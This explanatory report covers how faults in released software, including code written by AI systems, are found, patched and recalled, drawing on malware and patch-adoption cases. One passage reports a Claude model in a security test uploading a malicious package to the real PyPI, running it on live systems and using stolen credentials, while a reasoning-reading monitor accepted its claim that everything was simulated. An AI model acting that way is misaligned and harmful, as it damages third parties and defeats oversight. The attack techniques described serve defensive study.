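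Attackers may exploit a flaw while owners wait to install the fix. In the comments under Brockmeier's article, one developer warns that language models make it easy to work out which flaw a new release fixes and then write an attack. Another replies that attackers often can't try every website on the first day, so a week's delay is an acceptable risk for many owners. How long to wait depends on how exposed the software is. TaxDesk, which is open to the public and holds tax returns, should probably install such fixes sooner than an internal tool would.

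Attackers could also exploit exceptions to the waiting period. insanitybit suggests that an attacker who controls a package could report a vulnerability in its older versions, so that users skip the wait and install the malicious "fix" immediately.

### Code that waits longer than the user

An attacker can also make a payload dormant for longer than any reasonable cooldown. Pandya (2025), in *9 Malicious NuGet Packages Deliver Time-Delayed Destructive Payloads*, describes nine packages that a single account published in 2023 and 2024 on NuGet, the registry for Microsoft's .NET platform. The packages worked as advertised, but each contained about 20 lines of malicious code among thousands of useful ones.

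Most of the packages help programs use databases. One of them checks the date at every query and does nothing unusual until 8 August 2027. After that, each query has a 20% chance of shutting down the whole application, so a shop's application that makes 100 queries a minute would run for about three seconds. Others have a trigger date of 29 November 2028.

The packages had 9,488 downloads by November 2025, when researchers at the security company Socket reported them to NuGet. SC Media's *Time-delayed malware spread by nefarious NuGet packages* says they are no longer in the registry. They had been public for at least ten months, so a seven-day cooldown would have expired long before the report. A staged rollout would have revealed nothing either, however many copies it included, because none can crash before the trigger date.

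Socket's researchers found the database payloads by inspecting the code, 21 months before the first of them could activate. Testers could also have caught them by setting a computer's clock to 2029, although this wouldn't reveal a payload triggered by a secret input.

One of the nine packages, Sharp7Extend, is for programs that control industrial machinery. It starts causing random crashes immediately rather than years later. After 30 to 90 minutes, it also silently drops about 80% of the commands it should pass on, possibly including commands to safety systems. A staged rollout could in principle catch this, since the failures are frequent. But Pandya notes that they look like intermittent hardware trouble, which makes s small, and even one missed safety command may be unacceptable.

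### Code without a release date

Staged rollouts and cooldowns work only when somebody can hold back a release. When an AI system writes 80 lines of upload code separately for each of 50,000 developers, that code has no publication date, so no cooldown applies to it.

TaxDesk's owner can still release the next version, which contains the new lines, in stages. But one application may have too few users to reveal a rare fault. With 2,000 customers, even a full release would have only an 18% chance of revealing a fault that affects one customer in 10,000.

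The AI company has far more users and could release the model itself in stages, offering a new version to 1% of developers first. It would then need a measure to watch. Crashes and complaints about the model are easy to count, but the leaks would happen months later in applications that the company does not run.

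## Who notices a fault after release, and how soon?

The AI company can't see the leaks from the upload code, so somebody else has to notice them. The detection lag is the time from release until someone recognises a fault. It is often a few hours for openly malicious packages, but accidental flaws can go unnoticed for years because few people are looking for them and nothing visibly breaks.

People learn about faults through six main channels:

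| Channel | Finds most easily | Usually misses |
|---|---|---|
| Scanners at a package registry | Code that resembles known malware | Honest mistakes, dormant payloads, code outside the registry |
| Telemetry (automatic reports from running copies) | Crashes, errors, slowdowns | Harm that looks like normal use, copies that are offline |
| Users' reports | Problems a person can see | Harm to people who never learn of it |
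| Security researchers | Flaws in popular software with public code | Private code, neglected projects |
| AI systems that search for vulnerabilities | Flaws that a test can confirm | Broken rules that nobody wrote down, code they have no access to |
| Incident databases | Patterns across public cases | Anything nobody has reported |

### Malicious packages

Companies and volunteers scan new releases on the big registries and report suspicious ones. PyPI handled more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025, 66% of them within four hours and 92% within a day (PyPI, 2025). Those times start when a report arrives, so they exclude the time taken to find the package. In the LiteLLM attack, PyPI received its first report 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload and blocked the malicious versions 1 hour 12 minutes later. The releases in Santos-Grueiro's 12 incidents were similarly short-lived.

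Staffing probably explains part of the second delay. PyPI (2024) had one full-time security employee when it introduced quarantine, a way to block a package without permanently deleting it. Reports from trusted people can now trigger a quarantine automatically, as they did in 2026 after a malicious release of another package, telnyx.

### The package that a Claude model published

PyPI's defences also stopped a malicious package that an AI model had written and uploaded by itself. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a security test in which Claude Mythos 5 had to break into a fictional company. The model's instructions said it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, so the package went to the real registry.

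The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems before PyPI's security systems removed it. One of the 15 belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into the company's systems.

PyPI could remove the package without knowing who had made it. Anthropic discovered its model's role only after OpenAI disclosed a similar problem on 21 July 2026, which led Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 test runs. It found this break-in and two others, the earliest from April. Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests and notified PyPI and the affected organisations. At first it could reach only two of those organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

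In August, Anthropic found a fourth break-in, from January, in records that its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. In July it had mostly blamed the test setup for the break-ins, but by September it had concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly.

Anthropic also tested its newer monitors and found that those that block dangerous actions as they happen would have caught the upload. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed it, because it too accepted the model's argument that everything was a simulation. A monitor that relies on a model's own account of an artifact could make the same mistake.

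The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused harm, has an entry on these events. The entry consists of press articles and company statements published after the disclosure. Such a database can help people recognise a second case, but it couldn't have given anyone an earlier warning of this one.

### Why accidental flaws last for years

*Original Sin of npm* (Robinson, Ikram and colleagues, 2026) examines 1,515 known vulnerabilities in JavaScript packages. The median time from the first affected release to a fix was 59 months, estimated using survival analysis to account for vulnerabilities that still have no fix. Severity made little difference to how long a fix took.

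The 59 months include both detection and repair, because they run from the release of the flaw until a corrected version exists. Repair seems to be much the shorter part. *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (Sridharkumar, Al Hajj Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier npm study in which the median time from report to fix was 11 days. If repair was about that quick here, the flaw went undetected for nearly all of the 59 months.

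The figure could be too high or too low. The lag can look longer than it is because advisories often list every version before the fix as affected, without anyone checking when the flaw first appeared. The data also leave out flaws that nobody has found, which makes the lag look shorter.

Users may not know about a fault even after a fix exists. Robinson and colleagues found that 83.1% of the vulnerabilities had a fix before they became public. The median time from first affected release to publication was 71 months. Until a vulnerability is published, a scanner that compares TaxDesk's SBOM with a vulnerability database can't detect it.

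Sometimes even the person who fixes a flaw doesn't recognise it. Sridharkumar and colleagues examined 94 vulnerabilities that became public at least a year after their first trace on GitHub. In six cases, developers had patched the code before anyone reported a vulnerability, typically about seven months earlier. Similarly, someone tidying shelf-upload might add an ownership check without realising that earlier versions leak files, and TaxDesk's owner would see only a routine update.

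Across the 94 cases, the median time to patch was 9 days and the median time to disclose was 619 days. The researchers chose these cases because they were slow, so the 619-day median is not typical. Common causes of delay were late reporting to the US vulnerability database, misjudged severity and projects without active maintainers.

### A comparison with new drugs

Medicine has good data on problems that emerge after approval. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics Approved by the US Food and Drug Administration Between 2001 and 2010* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed 222 new drugs. For 71 (32%), the regulator or manufacturer later withdrew the drug, added a boxed warning (the most serious kind on a US drug label) or issued a public safety notice. The median time from approval to the first such event was 4.2 years. Only three drugs left the market for safety reasons.

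The delay is close to the 59 months for npm, but the drug study measures the time to an official action, while the npm study measures the time to a fix. The 32% is a share of all the new drugs in the study, and nobody has a comparable share for AI-written artifacts.

Some of the reasons for the delay apply to software too. Clinical trials include too few people to reveal rare harms, just as the first stage of a rollout can miss a rare fault. Doctors may later prescribe a drug to patients unlike those in the trial, much as a firm might open an internal tool to the public.

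Drug regulators have an easier job in other ways. A drug has a name and a known manufacturer, and doctors anywhere can report side effects to the same database. The 80 lines of upload code have none of these. But a rare side effect may appear only after many people have taken the drug, whereas anyone with the upload code can test it for a missing ownership check before any files leak.

### Telemetry, users' reports and privacy

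Telemetry can detect only what somebody decided to measure. For the upload fault, the ideal measure would be how often one user opens another user's file. But a developer who thought of counting this would probably have written the ownership check instead. A more general alarm could help, such as one that goes off when an account requests files 1041, 1042 and 1043 in quick succession. This would catch someone copying the whole collection, but not a customer who mistypes one number.

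That customer might tell TaxDesk, which might fix its own code without telling anyone else. If 50 applications each receive one complaint, nobody knows that 50 are affected. The people whose tax returns leaked may never find out.

Many people object to telemetry because it reveals what they do. A log of who opened which tax return would itself be sensitive. The maker can reduce the intrusion by asking for consent, or by collecting totals instead of logs. It can also use randomised response, a method from survey research. Suppose the maker wants to know how many copies had a certain error this week:

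1. Each copy flips a virtual coin. If it lands heads, the copy answers truthfully.
2. If it lands tails, the copy flips again and answers "yes" for heads and "no" for tails.

A single "yes" doesn't prove that the error occurred. But if a share p of the copies had the error, the expected share of "yes" answers is 1/4 + p/2, so the maker can estimate p from the total. With 50,000 copies, the standard deviation of the estimate is about 0.4 percentage points. Despite the noise added for privacy, the maker could easily detect an error that affects 2% of copies, but not one that affects one in 10,000. Even with 5 million copies, the standard deviation would be about four times that rate.

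Some copies of a program send no fault reports. They may run on a closed hospital network, or their users may have turned telemetry off. If only 30% of copies report, and these are otherwise like the rest, the first warning will come after about 3.3 times as many occurrences of a fault as it would if every copy reported. If the reporting copies differ from the rest, for example because only internal tools report, waiting longer may not reveal the fault.

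Privately modified copies can also be misleading, since they may still report the original version number. Code that an AI system wrote directly into TaxDesk sends no telemetry unless TaxDesk's owner adds it.

### AI systems that search for flaws

Searching code with AI became a major way of finding faults in 2026. In April, Anthropic gave about 50 partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong security skills. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in their software in about a month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Claude model.

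Cornelißen (2026) reports in *100.000 CVEs* that the number of new CVE records (the standard public entries for vulnerabilities) passed 100,000 on 13 November, compared with about 48,000 in all of 2025. Josh Bressers of the security company VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI searches for vulnerabilities. Anthropic is credited in only 442 of the records, so most of the increase came from elsewhere.

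These counts don't show that the detection lag is getting shorter. When AI finds a flaw from 2006, the discovery adds a 20-year lag to the data, even though it may save users from several more years of exposure. A fairer measure would be how long flaws introduced in 2026 go undetected, but that will take years to learn.

It is also unclear how well AI search finds faults like the one in the upload code. Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026) lists about 95 CVE records from its open-source work. About 70% are memory errors, and only two fall under broken authorisation, the class that best fits the upload fault. This is partly because many of the projects Anthropic searched are written in C, where memory errors are common. The two cases still show that AI can find such faults.

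This channel has a large advantage over SBOMs and labels for code without a name, because TaxDesk's owner can ask an AI system to search the whole application, including the 80 lines, without knowing who wrote them. The owner can also fix those lines without waiting for an outside maintainer. Anthropic's business customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic says this was faster than open-source patching largely because the companies were fixing their own code.

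### Can maintainers keep up?

Faults in open-source software have been found faster than they have been fixed. The table compares the current figures on Anthropic's dashboard with those from May, which Openwall (2026) preserved on a security mailing list.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Findings reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
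| Not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The backlog tripled even though the share with a patch doubled. Some of the backlog may be false alarms or bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix, and Anthropic may not know about every patch.

Findings can also wait for review before they reach maintainers. Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidate findings, but outside firms had reviewed only 6,376, of which they confirmed 94.2% as real. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports to maintainers without this independent review, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings.

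Maintainers then have to check those reports. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) notes that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. VulnCheck also counted 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger, compared with 629 on the dashboard. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared VulnCheck's criticism with Anthropic's data and concluded that it was partly justified and partly based on a misreading. Neither count includes flaws that partners find and quietly fix in their own products.

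Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, ended its payments for bug reports in February 2026 after a flood of worthless AI-written ones. By October the reports were mostly good, but Stenberg (2026) explains in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* that better reports take longer to assess, from hours to days, and rarely include a fix. Once someone has confirmed the flaw, fixing it is usually quick. Other projects still receive low-quality submissions. Zorz (2026), in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*, reports a Linux Foundation survey in which maintainers of large projects ranked burnout as their top concern.

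Filtering AI findings before anyone contacts a maintainer can help. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. But someone still has to check the findings, and some maintainers have asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

Patching faster has its own risks. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) lists November outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, the US Federal Aviation Administration and elsewhere, which suggest that hurried patches are breaking things.

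### Do attackers gain as much?

Attackers can use the same tools and have less work to do, because they need only one flaw they can exploit and don't have to write a report or wait for a maintainer. But defenders can search private source code that attackers can't see, and one fix can protect everyone who installs it.

So far, exploitation seems to have grown roughly in line with discovery. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Google counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities in those eight months and 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate rose by about two thirds. VulnCheck, which uses a broader count, finds that the exploited share has stayed at about 1.4%. Because disclosures have doubled, a stable share still means twice as many exploited flaws, and neither count includes unnoticed attacks.

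In May, Google reported finding the first exploit it believes an attacker developed with AI for a previously unknown flaw. Google may have stopped the attacker from using it. But most of the recent growth comes from flaws that are already public. Google's researchers think attackers may find it easier to have AI compare a patched version with the old one than to search for a new flaw.

The usual practice of keeping a flaw secret until a fix is ready is becoming less effective. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn small public clues about a flaw into a working attack. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announces that the company will normally wait 30 days instead of 90 before publishing serious flaws, and 45 days for others. The shorter wait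 gives attackers less time to use a flaw before users hear of it, but it also gives overloaded maintainers less time to fix it.

Once a flaw is made public, attackers try to exploit it before the owners of affected copies can fix them. For example, an AI agent found a serious flaw in software from the security company BeyondTrust. Google saw one group of attackers exploiting it within four days of disclosure, and five more within a week.

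## Can released copies be revoked or patched?

Revocation means making an artifact unavailable or unusable. Makers and registries can often stop new installations within hours, but a recall's reach, the share of copies in use that it ever gets to, is usually limited because many copies have no connection to anyone who could fix them. When attackers start exploiting a flaw within days of its disclosure, owners have only those days to fix or switch off their copies.

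### Six mechanisms, from weakest to strongest

| Mechanism | Copies it reaches | Copies that are offline | If the mechanism itself fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to users | Those whose owners read it and act | Owners may still hear of it | Nobody acts, or people act on a false warning |
| Removal from a registry | Future installations only | Keep working | Harmful releases stay up, or harmless ones disappear |
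| Block list or revoked certificate | Those on systems that check | Run under an old list, or with no check | Harmful copies run, or harmless ones stop |
| Remote switch | Those that contact the maker's server | Never get the order | An intruder can stop every connected copy |
| Automatic update | Connected copies that accept updates | Keep the old version until they reconnect | One bad update reaches everyone |
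| Permission that expires | All that enforce the expiry date | Stop when the permission runs out | Harmless copies stop because they can't renew |

A notice leaves all the work to the owner. In October 2026, WordPress' *Critical PHP Security Release* (2026) urged site owners to act on two severe flaws in PHP, the programming language WordPress runs on. WordPress can update its own software on many sites, but it could not patch PHP for them, because PHP usually comes from a hosting company or whoever runs the server.

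A registry can remove a package quickly, but package managers don't delete installed copies from people's computers when it does. Removal can also do harm. In 2016, a developer withdrew left-pad, an 11-line JavaScript package, from npm, and many projects that depended on it could no longer build until npm restored it.

Operating systems and security programs can use a block list to refuse specific files. The list often identifies a file by its hash, so a copy with even one changed character won't match. Revoking a developer's signing certificate covers more, because the system can then reject everything signed with it, including sound programs. Neither method would affect the upload code that developers pasted into their own projects.

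A remote switch can disable only part of a released library. If shelf-upload checked Shelf Software's server every hour for permission to return files, the company could turn off downloads without stopping uploads. But many owners would object to a library that regularly contacts its maker, and the switch wouldn't work on a closed network.

Automatic updates can patch released copies. Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026) reports that WordPress turned on forced automatic updates for the versions affected by a severe flaw in July 2026. According to Wiz's *Exploitation in the Wild of wp2shell*, 60% of organisations using WordPress had at least one vulnerable copy when the flaw became public, and 50% still did a day later. The share with a vulnerable server exposed to the internet fell from 25% to 10% in the same period. Forced updates therefore left many copies vulnerable on the first day,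 though those exposed to the internet were apparently fixed sooner.

With an expiring permission, each copy needs a new signed approval from time to time, and the maker revokes a copy by no longer issuing approvals for it. This is the only mechanism in the table that can stop a copy that is offline. It needs a clock the user can't turn back and a check for approval the user can't remove, but anyone with the program's source code can usually remove the check.

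### The axios compromise

The March 2026 attack on axios shows the difference between stopping new installations and repairing old ones. Axios is a JavaScript library for sending web requests, and about 174,000 npm packages depend on it. Datadog Security Labs' *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT* (2026) reconstructs the attack.

On 31 March, an attacker used a maintainer's hijacked npm account to publish two malicious releases of axios, version 1.14.1 at 00:21 UTC and version 0.30.4 at 01:00. The source code of 1.14.1 was identical to the previous version's, but the release listed a new dependency called plain-crypto-js. When npm installs a package, it automatically runs any installation script the package contains. The script in plain-crypto-js downloaded a remote access trojan, a program that lets an attacker control someone else's computer. Installing the release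 was therefore enough to infect a computer, even if the developer never ran axios. The attacker had also marked 1.14.1 as the latest version, so anyone who didn't ask for a particular version got it.

Another maintainer began to respond at 01:38, but the hijacked account had higher permissions, so the second maintainer couldn't lock it out or stop the attacker from undoing fixes. The attacker also controlled the first maintainer's GitHub account and used it to delete two public warnings. The second maintainer eventually contacted npm directly. npm replaced plain-crypto-js with a harmless placeholder at 03:25, then removed both axios releases and revoked the project's publishing tokens at about 03:40.

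From then on, new installations got a clean version. But removing the malicious releases did not clean computers that had installed one in those three hours, because the trojan was a separate program outside the axios package. On Windows, the attack also added an entry that downloaded the malicious program again at every login. A programming mistake kept the Windows trojan from starting, but the attacker could have supplied a working version later.

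The installation script also deleted itself and put a clean description file in its place, so an owner inspecting the installed package would have found no sign of the script. A component list made the next day might also have missed it if the project had returned to the clean version by then. To find affected computers, owners needed records of what each computer had installed that night or of connections to the attacker's server.

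Removal couldn't undo the theft of passwords and keys, which keep working until their owners replace them. Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, reported that the attackers had stolen credentials and advised organisations to return to a safe version, search affected computers for further malware, and treat every credential on them as stolen and replace it. Datadog Security Labs found bugs in the Windows and Linux versions of the malware that probably limited the theft, but owners couldn't rely on that in the first few days.

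Patching the upload fault has the same problem. Version 2.3.2 of shelf-upload could prevent further leaks, but it can't take back a tax return that a stranger has already downloaded.

### How long do fixes take to arrive?

An accidental flaw is usually fixed through a corrected release that each project has to adopt. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* followed 832 vulnerabilities in Java libraries distributed through Maven. The researchers identified 44,450 cases in which a project depended on a vulnerable library, and could determine when the project adopted the fix in 1,677 of them.

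In 85.3% of those 1,677 cases, the project adopted the fix after the vulnerability had appeared in the US vulnerability database, with a median delay of 88 days after disclosure. Maintainers had released a fix before disclosure for about 82% of the vulnerabilities with complete dates, so they usually did not cause the delay. For the rest, projects had no fix to install for anywhere from a few days to more than four months.

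Projects that used Dependabot adopted fixes sooner, especially with its version updates, which don't wait for an advisory as its security updates do.

| Dependabot use when the project adopted the fix | Cases | Median delay after the fix came out | Delayed over 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None found | 993 | 110.6 days | 52.9% |
| Security updates | 542 | 73.2 days | 46.9% |
| Version updates | 142 | 10.4 days | 31.0% |

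These medians leave out copies that were never updated. Suppose 1,000 projects depend on shelf-upload, 400 of them eventually install the fix, and half of those do so within 30 days. The median delay among adopters is 30 days, but on day 30 only 200 of the 1,000 projects have the fix, and 600 never install it. The Maven study has adoption dates for just 3.8% of its cases. Some of the others may have adopted the fix without leaving a usable date, so the study can't show what share of projects a recall would reach.

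Projects also weren't randomly assigned to use automation, so the difference between 10.4 and 110.6 days doesn't measure its effect on a typical project. Teams that turn on version updates may be more careful, or have better tests and more time. Another bias may make automation look slower than it is, because the researchers recorded whether Dependabot was in use on the day a project adopted the fix. A neglected project that turned it on after two years and then installed the fix would count as a slow automated case.

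Still, automation itself probably helps. Projects mostly adopted fixes as part of routine maintenance rather than in response to a warning. The researchers read 171 of the proposals and issues linked to these updates, and only 12 mentioned the vulnerability. In the most common sequence, someone opened the proposal a median of 105 days after disclosure and the project adopted the fix the same day. Most of the delay came before anyone proposed the update, and version updates automate the proposal.

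*CVE Breadcrumbs* (Garcia, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that across 24,285 libraries from the Apache Software Foundation, the median time from disclosure to the first release without the vulnerability was 117 days. This seems to conflict with the Maven study, in which most fixes came before disclosure. The results probably differ because Garcia and colleagues scanned the libraries' files for known vulnerabilities, so their figure can include libraries that were slow to replace a vulnerable component from another project. A fix may have to pass through several such projects before it reaches an application like TaxDesk.

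Fixes reach phones through an even longer chain. A Linux kernel fix goes first into Linux's long-term versions, then into Google's Android version, and then into the phone maker's firmware, which the user has to install. *Aftershock* (Shehada and Qian, 2026) found that fixes took a median of 181 days to appear in firmware for Google's Pixel 9 and Pixel 10. That median is based on only eight cases (each is one flaw on one phone model) and includes only flaws that Google fixed during the study. It could easily be off by months, and it is weak evidence about other manufacturers.

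The same study has better data on an earlier step, the arrival of fixes in Google's Android kernel branches. The median delay was 21.5 days for the 201 cases with a fix, but at least 71.4 days when Shehada and Qian also counted the cases that still had none.

### How a patch helps attackers

A public fix also shows attackers where the flaw is. If version 2.3.2 of shelf-upload adds one line that checks whether the current user owns the file, anyone who compares the two versions can see that 2.3.1 lacks this check. An attacker then only has to find a site that still runs 2.3.1 and request another user's file.

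AI agents make it much cheaper to turn public fixes for harder flaws into attacks. Shehada and Qian gave agents public Linux fixes and asked them to build attacks on Android that run from an ordinary app. Of 152 candidate flaws, the agents reproduced 38 and built working attacks for 17, though an attacker may need only one. A successful attack took a median of 14.3 hours of agent time and $321 in model fees. The researchers used publicly available models, and most trials on real Pixel phones succeeded.

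The disclosure of the two PHP flaws in October 2026 was less orderly, because information leaked before the patch. The flaws could let an attacker without an account run code on a server (The PHP Foundation, *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security*, 2026). Whittaker (2026) estimates in *PHP had a rough week for security* that PHP powers about 70% of websites.

The times in the table come from the foundation's account, quoted by Willison (2026); Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026); and OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026), which reports what a security company's decoy servers recorded.

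| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 October | First known attempt to exploit a flaw |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' identifiers begin to circulate online |
| 20 October, 19:30 | PHP announces the coming release earlier than planned |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | A security firm mistakenly publishes a video of its attack |
| 20 October, 21:57 | OffSeq's decoys receive a first request resembling one type of attack |
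| 21 October, about 14:00 | PHP publishes the fix, a day earlier than planned |
| 21 October, 16:21 | OffSeq's decoys receive a first request of a second type |

Some attempts came before the patch, so it can't have caused them. Arghire reports that mass activity began shortly after the release, and the second type of attack reached OffSeq's decoys within two and a half hours. Attackers probably learned something from the patch, but they may also have used the video, which the foundation says sped up the development of attacks.

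The WordPress flaw from July is clearer evidence. *Ninety minutes from patch to attack*, from UT Austin RSOC, a security centre at the University of Texas, puts the time between patch and attack at an hour and a half. *One missing array element*, from the security company Securonix, reports that people used AI to compare the patched and unpatched versions, and that public attack code appeared before most administrators had updated. In another case, Willison reports that a website belonging to Anil Madhavapeddy, who helps maintain the OCaml language, began receiving probes for a flaw about ten minutes after a patch was up for discussion.

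Owners can't match these times by hand. On the day of the PHP release, many spent hours working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the fixed package and how to tell whether it had arrived, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). In Barnes's interview *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (2026), a security engineer at the PHP Foundation discussed why PHP fixes reach servers more slowly than browser updates reach users. A browser's maker can usually send an update straight to each copy, while many servers get PHP from a Linux distribution or a hosting company that prepares its own package.

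The flaws went back to PHP 5.4, but OffSeq lists fixed releases only for versions 8.2 to 8.5 and source-code patches only for 7.4 to 8.1. The owner of a server running a version older than 7.4 had to upgrade, find an unofficial fix or take the site offline.

By 30 October, Whittaker judged that a wave of mass hacks had been largely averted. This is encouraging, but few libraries would get as much attention as PHP, which had worldwide press coverage, government warnings and many professional administrators.

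Maintainers can respond to this problem by releasing a fix without saying that it concerns security, as they did for 43% of the vulnerabilities in the Maven study. But owners then have no special reason to install it quickly. Where the maintainer had quietly released the fix before disclosure, 88.3% of the dated adoptions came after the flaw was public. Quiet fixes work best with automatic updates, which don't depend on the owner knowing why a release matters.

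### Can AI agents write the fixes?

AI agents already write some security fixes. *Agents on the Patch Path* found 448 reviewed GitHub advisories that link to a commit crediting an agent. In a slightly larger group of 469 advisories, more than half concerned high or critical flaws. GitHub took a mean of 22.0 days to review an advisory in that group, compared with 19.5 days for others from the same months, but the difference could be chance. The study does not measure how quickly agents wrote the fixes or whether the fixes worked.

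Writing code is often a small part of the delay in releasing a patch. A security audit found signs of one of the two PHP flaws in 2024. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that work on a fix stalled for months because the team decided by consensus and feared that each option would cause other problems, such as breaking outside developers' extensions. An agent could have drafted every option in a day, but the team would still have had to choose one.

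Administrative steps can also delay a recall. Willison quotes Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying tool rclone, saying that GitHub now takes three to four weeks to assign a vulnerability identifier, up from two or three days. Craig-Wood therefore has to publish fixes before the identifiers exist, and scanners that look for known vulnerabilities may not flag the old version until later.

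Agents may help more after an update has been proposed, by testing it and repairing whatever it breaks. They could also help decide which fixes are urgent. Only three of the 17 flaws that Shehada and Qian's agents exploited appeared in Android's security bulletins during the study. Shehada and Qian suggest that maintainers could use the same kind of automation to recognise such flaws early.

The 80 lines that an AI system wrote separately into each of 50,000 applications can't be fixed with one corrected release, so each application needs its own fix. Before coding agents, that would have meant 50,000 small programming jobs. Now each owner who hears about the fault could have an agent find and repair the local version cheaply.

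### Who should hold the switch?

Any mechanism that can repair 50,000 applications in an hour can also damage them just as quickly. In 2020, attackers hid malicious code in updates to network-management software from the company SolarWinds. The updates had the company's valid signature, and as many as 18,000 customers received them. Customers who updated promptly were more exposed, so waiting before installing updates gives some protection against this kind of attack.

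Revocation can also cause harm without an attacker. Suppose a hospital uses shelf-upload to pass scans between departments, and everyone on staff who can log in is allowed to see every scan. The missing ownership check does no harm there, but a block list that disables the library could delay treatment. The hospital can know this and the maker and the registry can't, which is a good argument for letting owners decide when to stop a running copy.

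However, owners don't bear all the harm. If TaxDesk's owner ignores a warning, its customers lose their privacy, and they can't turn the application off themselves. Some owners have gone out of business or forgotten that their application exists. Leaving every decision to the owner would protect hospitals from mistaken shutdowns, but abandoned applications would keep leaking data indefinitely.

A sensible compromise is to make reversible actions easier to take. A registry can block new installations on modest evidence, because it can restore the package an hour later. Stopping copies that are already running should require stronger evidence and approval from more than one person, with exceptions for vital systems. The axios case supports giving the registry the power to block installations, since the hijacked account had higher permissions than the honest maintainer's and only npm could overrule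 it.

Requiring several keys can protect against both theft and absence. Suppose three people each hold a key, each key has a 1% chance of being stolen in a given year, and each person has a 10% chance of being unreachable in an emergency. If these events are independent:

| Rule | Chance that an attacker gets enough keys | Chance that enough keyholders are available |
|---|---|---|
| One key, held by one person | 1% | 90% |
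| Any two of three keys | 0.03% | 97.2% |
| All three keys | 0.0001% | 72.9% |

The two-of-three rule makes both theft and delay less likely than a single key does. Requiring all three keys makes theft very unlikely, but more than a quarter of emergency recalls would have to wait. The calculation underestimates the risk of theft if one break-in can expose several keys, for example because the holders work at the same company and use the same password manager.

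Limiting what a switch can do also reduces the harm an attacker can cause by taking it over. If the switch only turns off downloads, the attacker can cause an outage, but with control of an update channel, they can install anything, including a program that steals every file.

### Should a copy stop when it can't check?

A copy that can't reach the server it checks for recalls can either keep working (fail open) or stop (fail closed). Failing open keeps useful services running, but an attacker may be able to defeat a recall just by blocking the connection. Failing closed prevents this, but a broken server can stop every copy, including those with no fault.

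A check designed to fail open can still interfere with programs when its server is slow. In November 2020, Macs had trouble opening programs because an Apple server that checked developers' certificates had become very slow. The check was supposed to let programs run if it couldn't reach the server, and Macs with no internet connection did skip it and work normally.

Copies with expiring permissions stop working when those permissions run out, so the length of the permission matters. Suppose each of the 50,000 copies of shelf-upload needs a new permission every seven days, with renewals spread evenly over the week. If Shelf Software stops issuing permissions, every copy that enforces the rule will stop within seven days, even if it is offline. But if copies renew only at the last moment and the company's server is down for three days, about 21,000 of them will stop when the company didn't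 intend them to.

Early renewal solves most of this problem. If each copy starts trying to renew its seven-day permission after three and a half days, it will have at least three and a half days left when the server goes down, so a three-day outage will not stop any copies. A revoked copy will still stop within seven days. Someone would have to bring a new permission by hand each week to copies on closed networks, and many owners would reject a library that required this.

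Expiry can also happen by accident. In May 2019, Mozilla let a certificate expire that Firefox used to check add-ons, and the browser disabled add-ons for many users. These included privacy and security tools, so failing closed left some users less protected.

Whether a system should fail closed or fail open depends on how much harm stopping it would do and whether someone else can do the job in the meantime. TaxDesk should probably fail closed, because most customers can wait a day to see an old tax return and a leak is permanent. The hospital's scan system should probably fail open and alert its staff. Often a system can also shut down only in part, for example by accepting new files but refusing to show old ones. Companies and governments made a similar decision during the PHP emergency, when they took hundreds of websites offline, as Greig reports.

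### Files that nobody can call back

All six mechanisms depend on a link between the copy and the outside world, even if only an owner who reads the news or a program that checks the date. A plain downloaded file may have no such link. A design on a memory stick or a function pasted into a private project will stay as it is until someone changes it.

An important example is open model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, which its developer publishes for anyone to download. If the developer later discovers that the model writes dangerous code, the hosting site can remove the file, but people who already have it can keep using it offline and share it under another name. They can also train it further, which produces a different file that a hash-based block list won't detect. The developer could build an expiry date into the program that runs the model, but people can run the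 same weights in other programs that don't have one.

A company that keeps its model on its own servers can withdraw it from everyone at once. That would stop the model from writing more upload code without an ownership check, but the code it has already written would still be in 50,000 applications.

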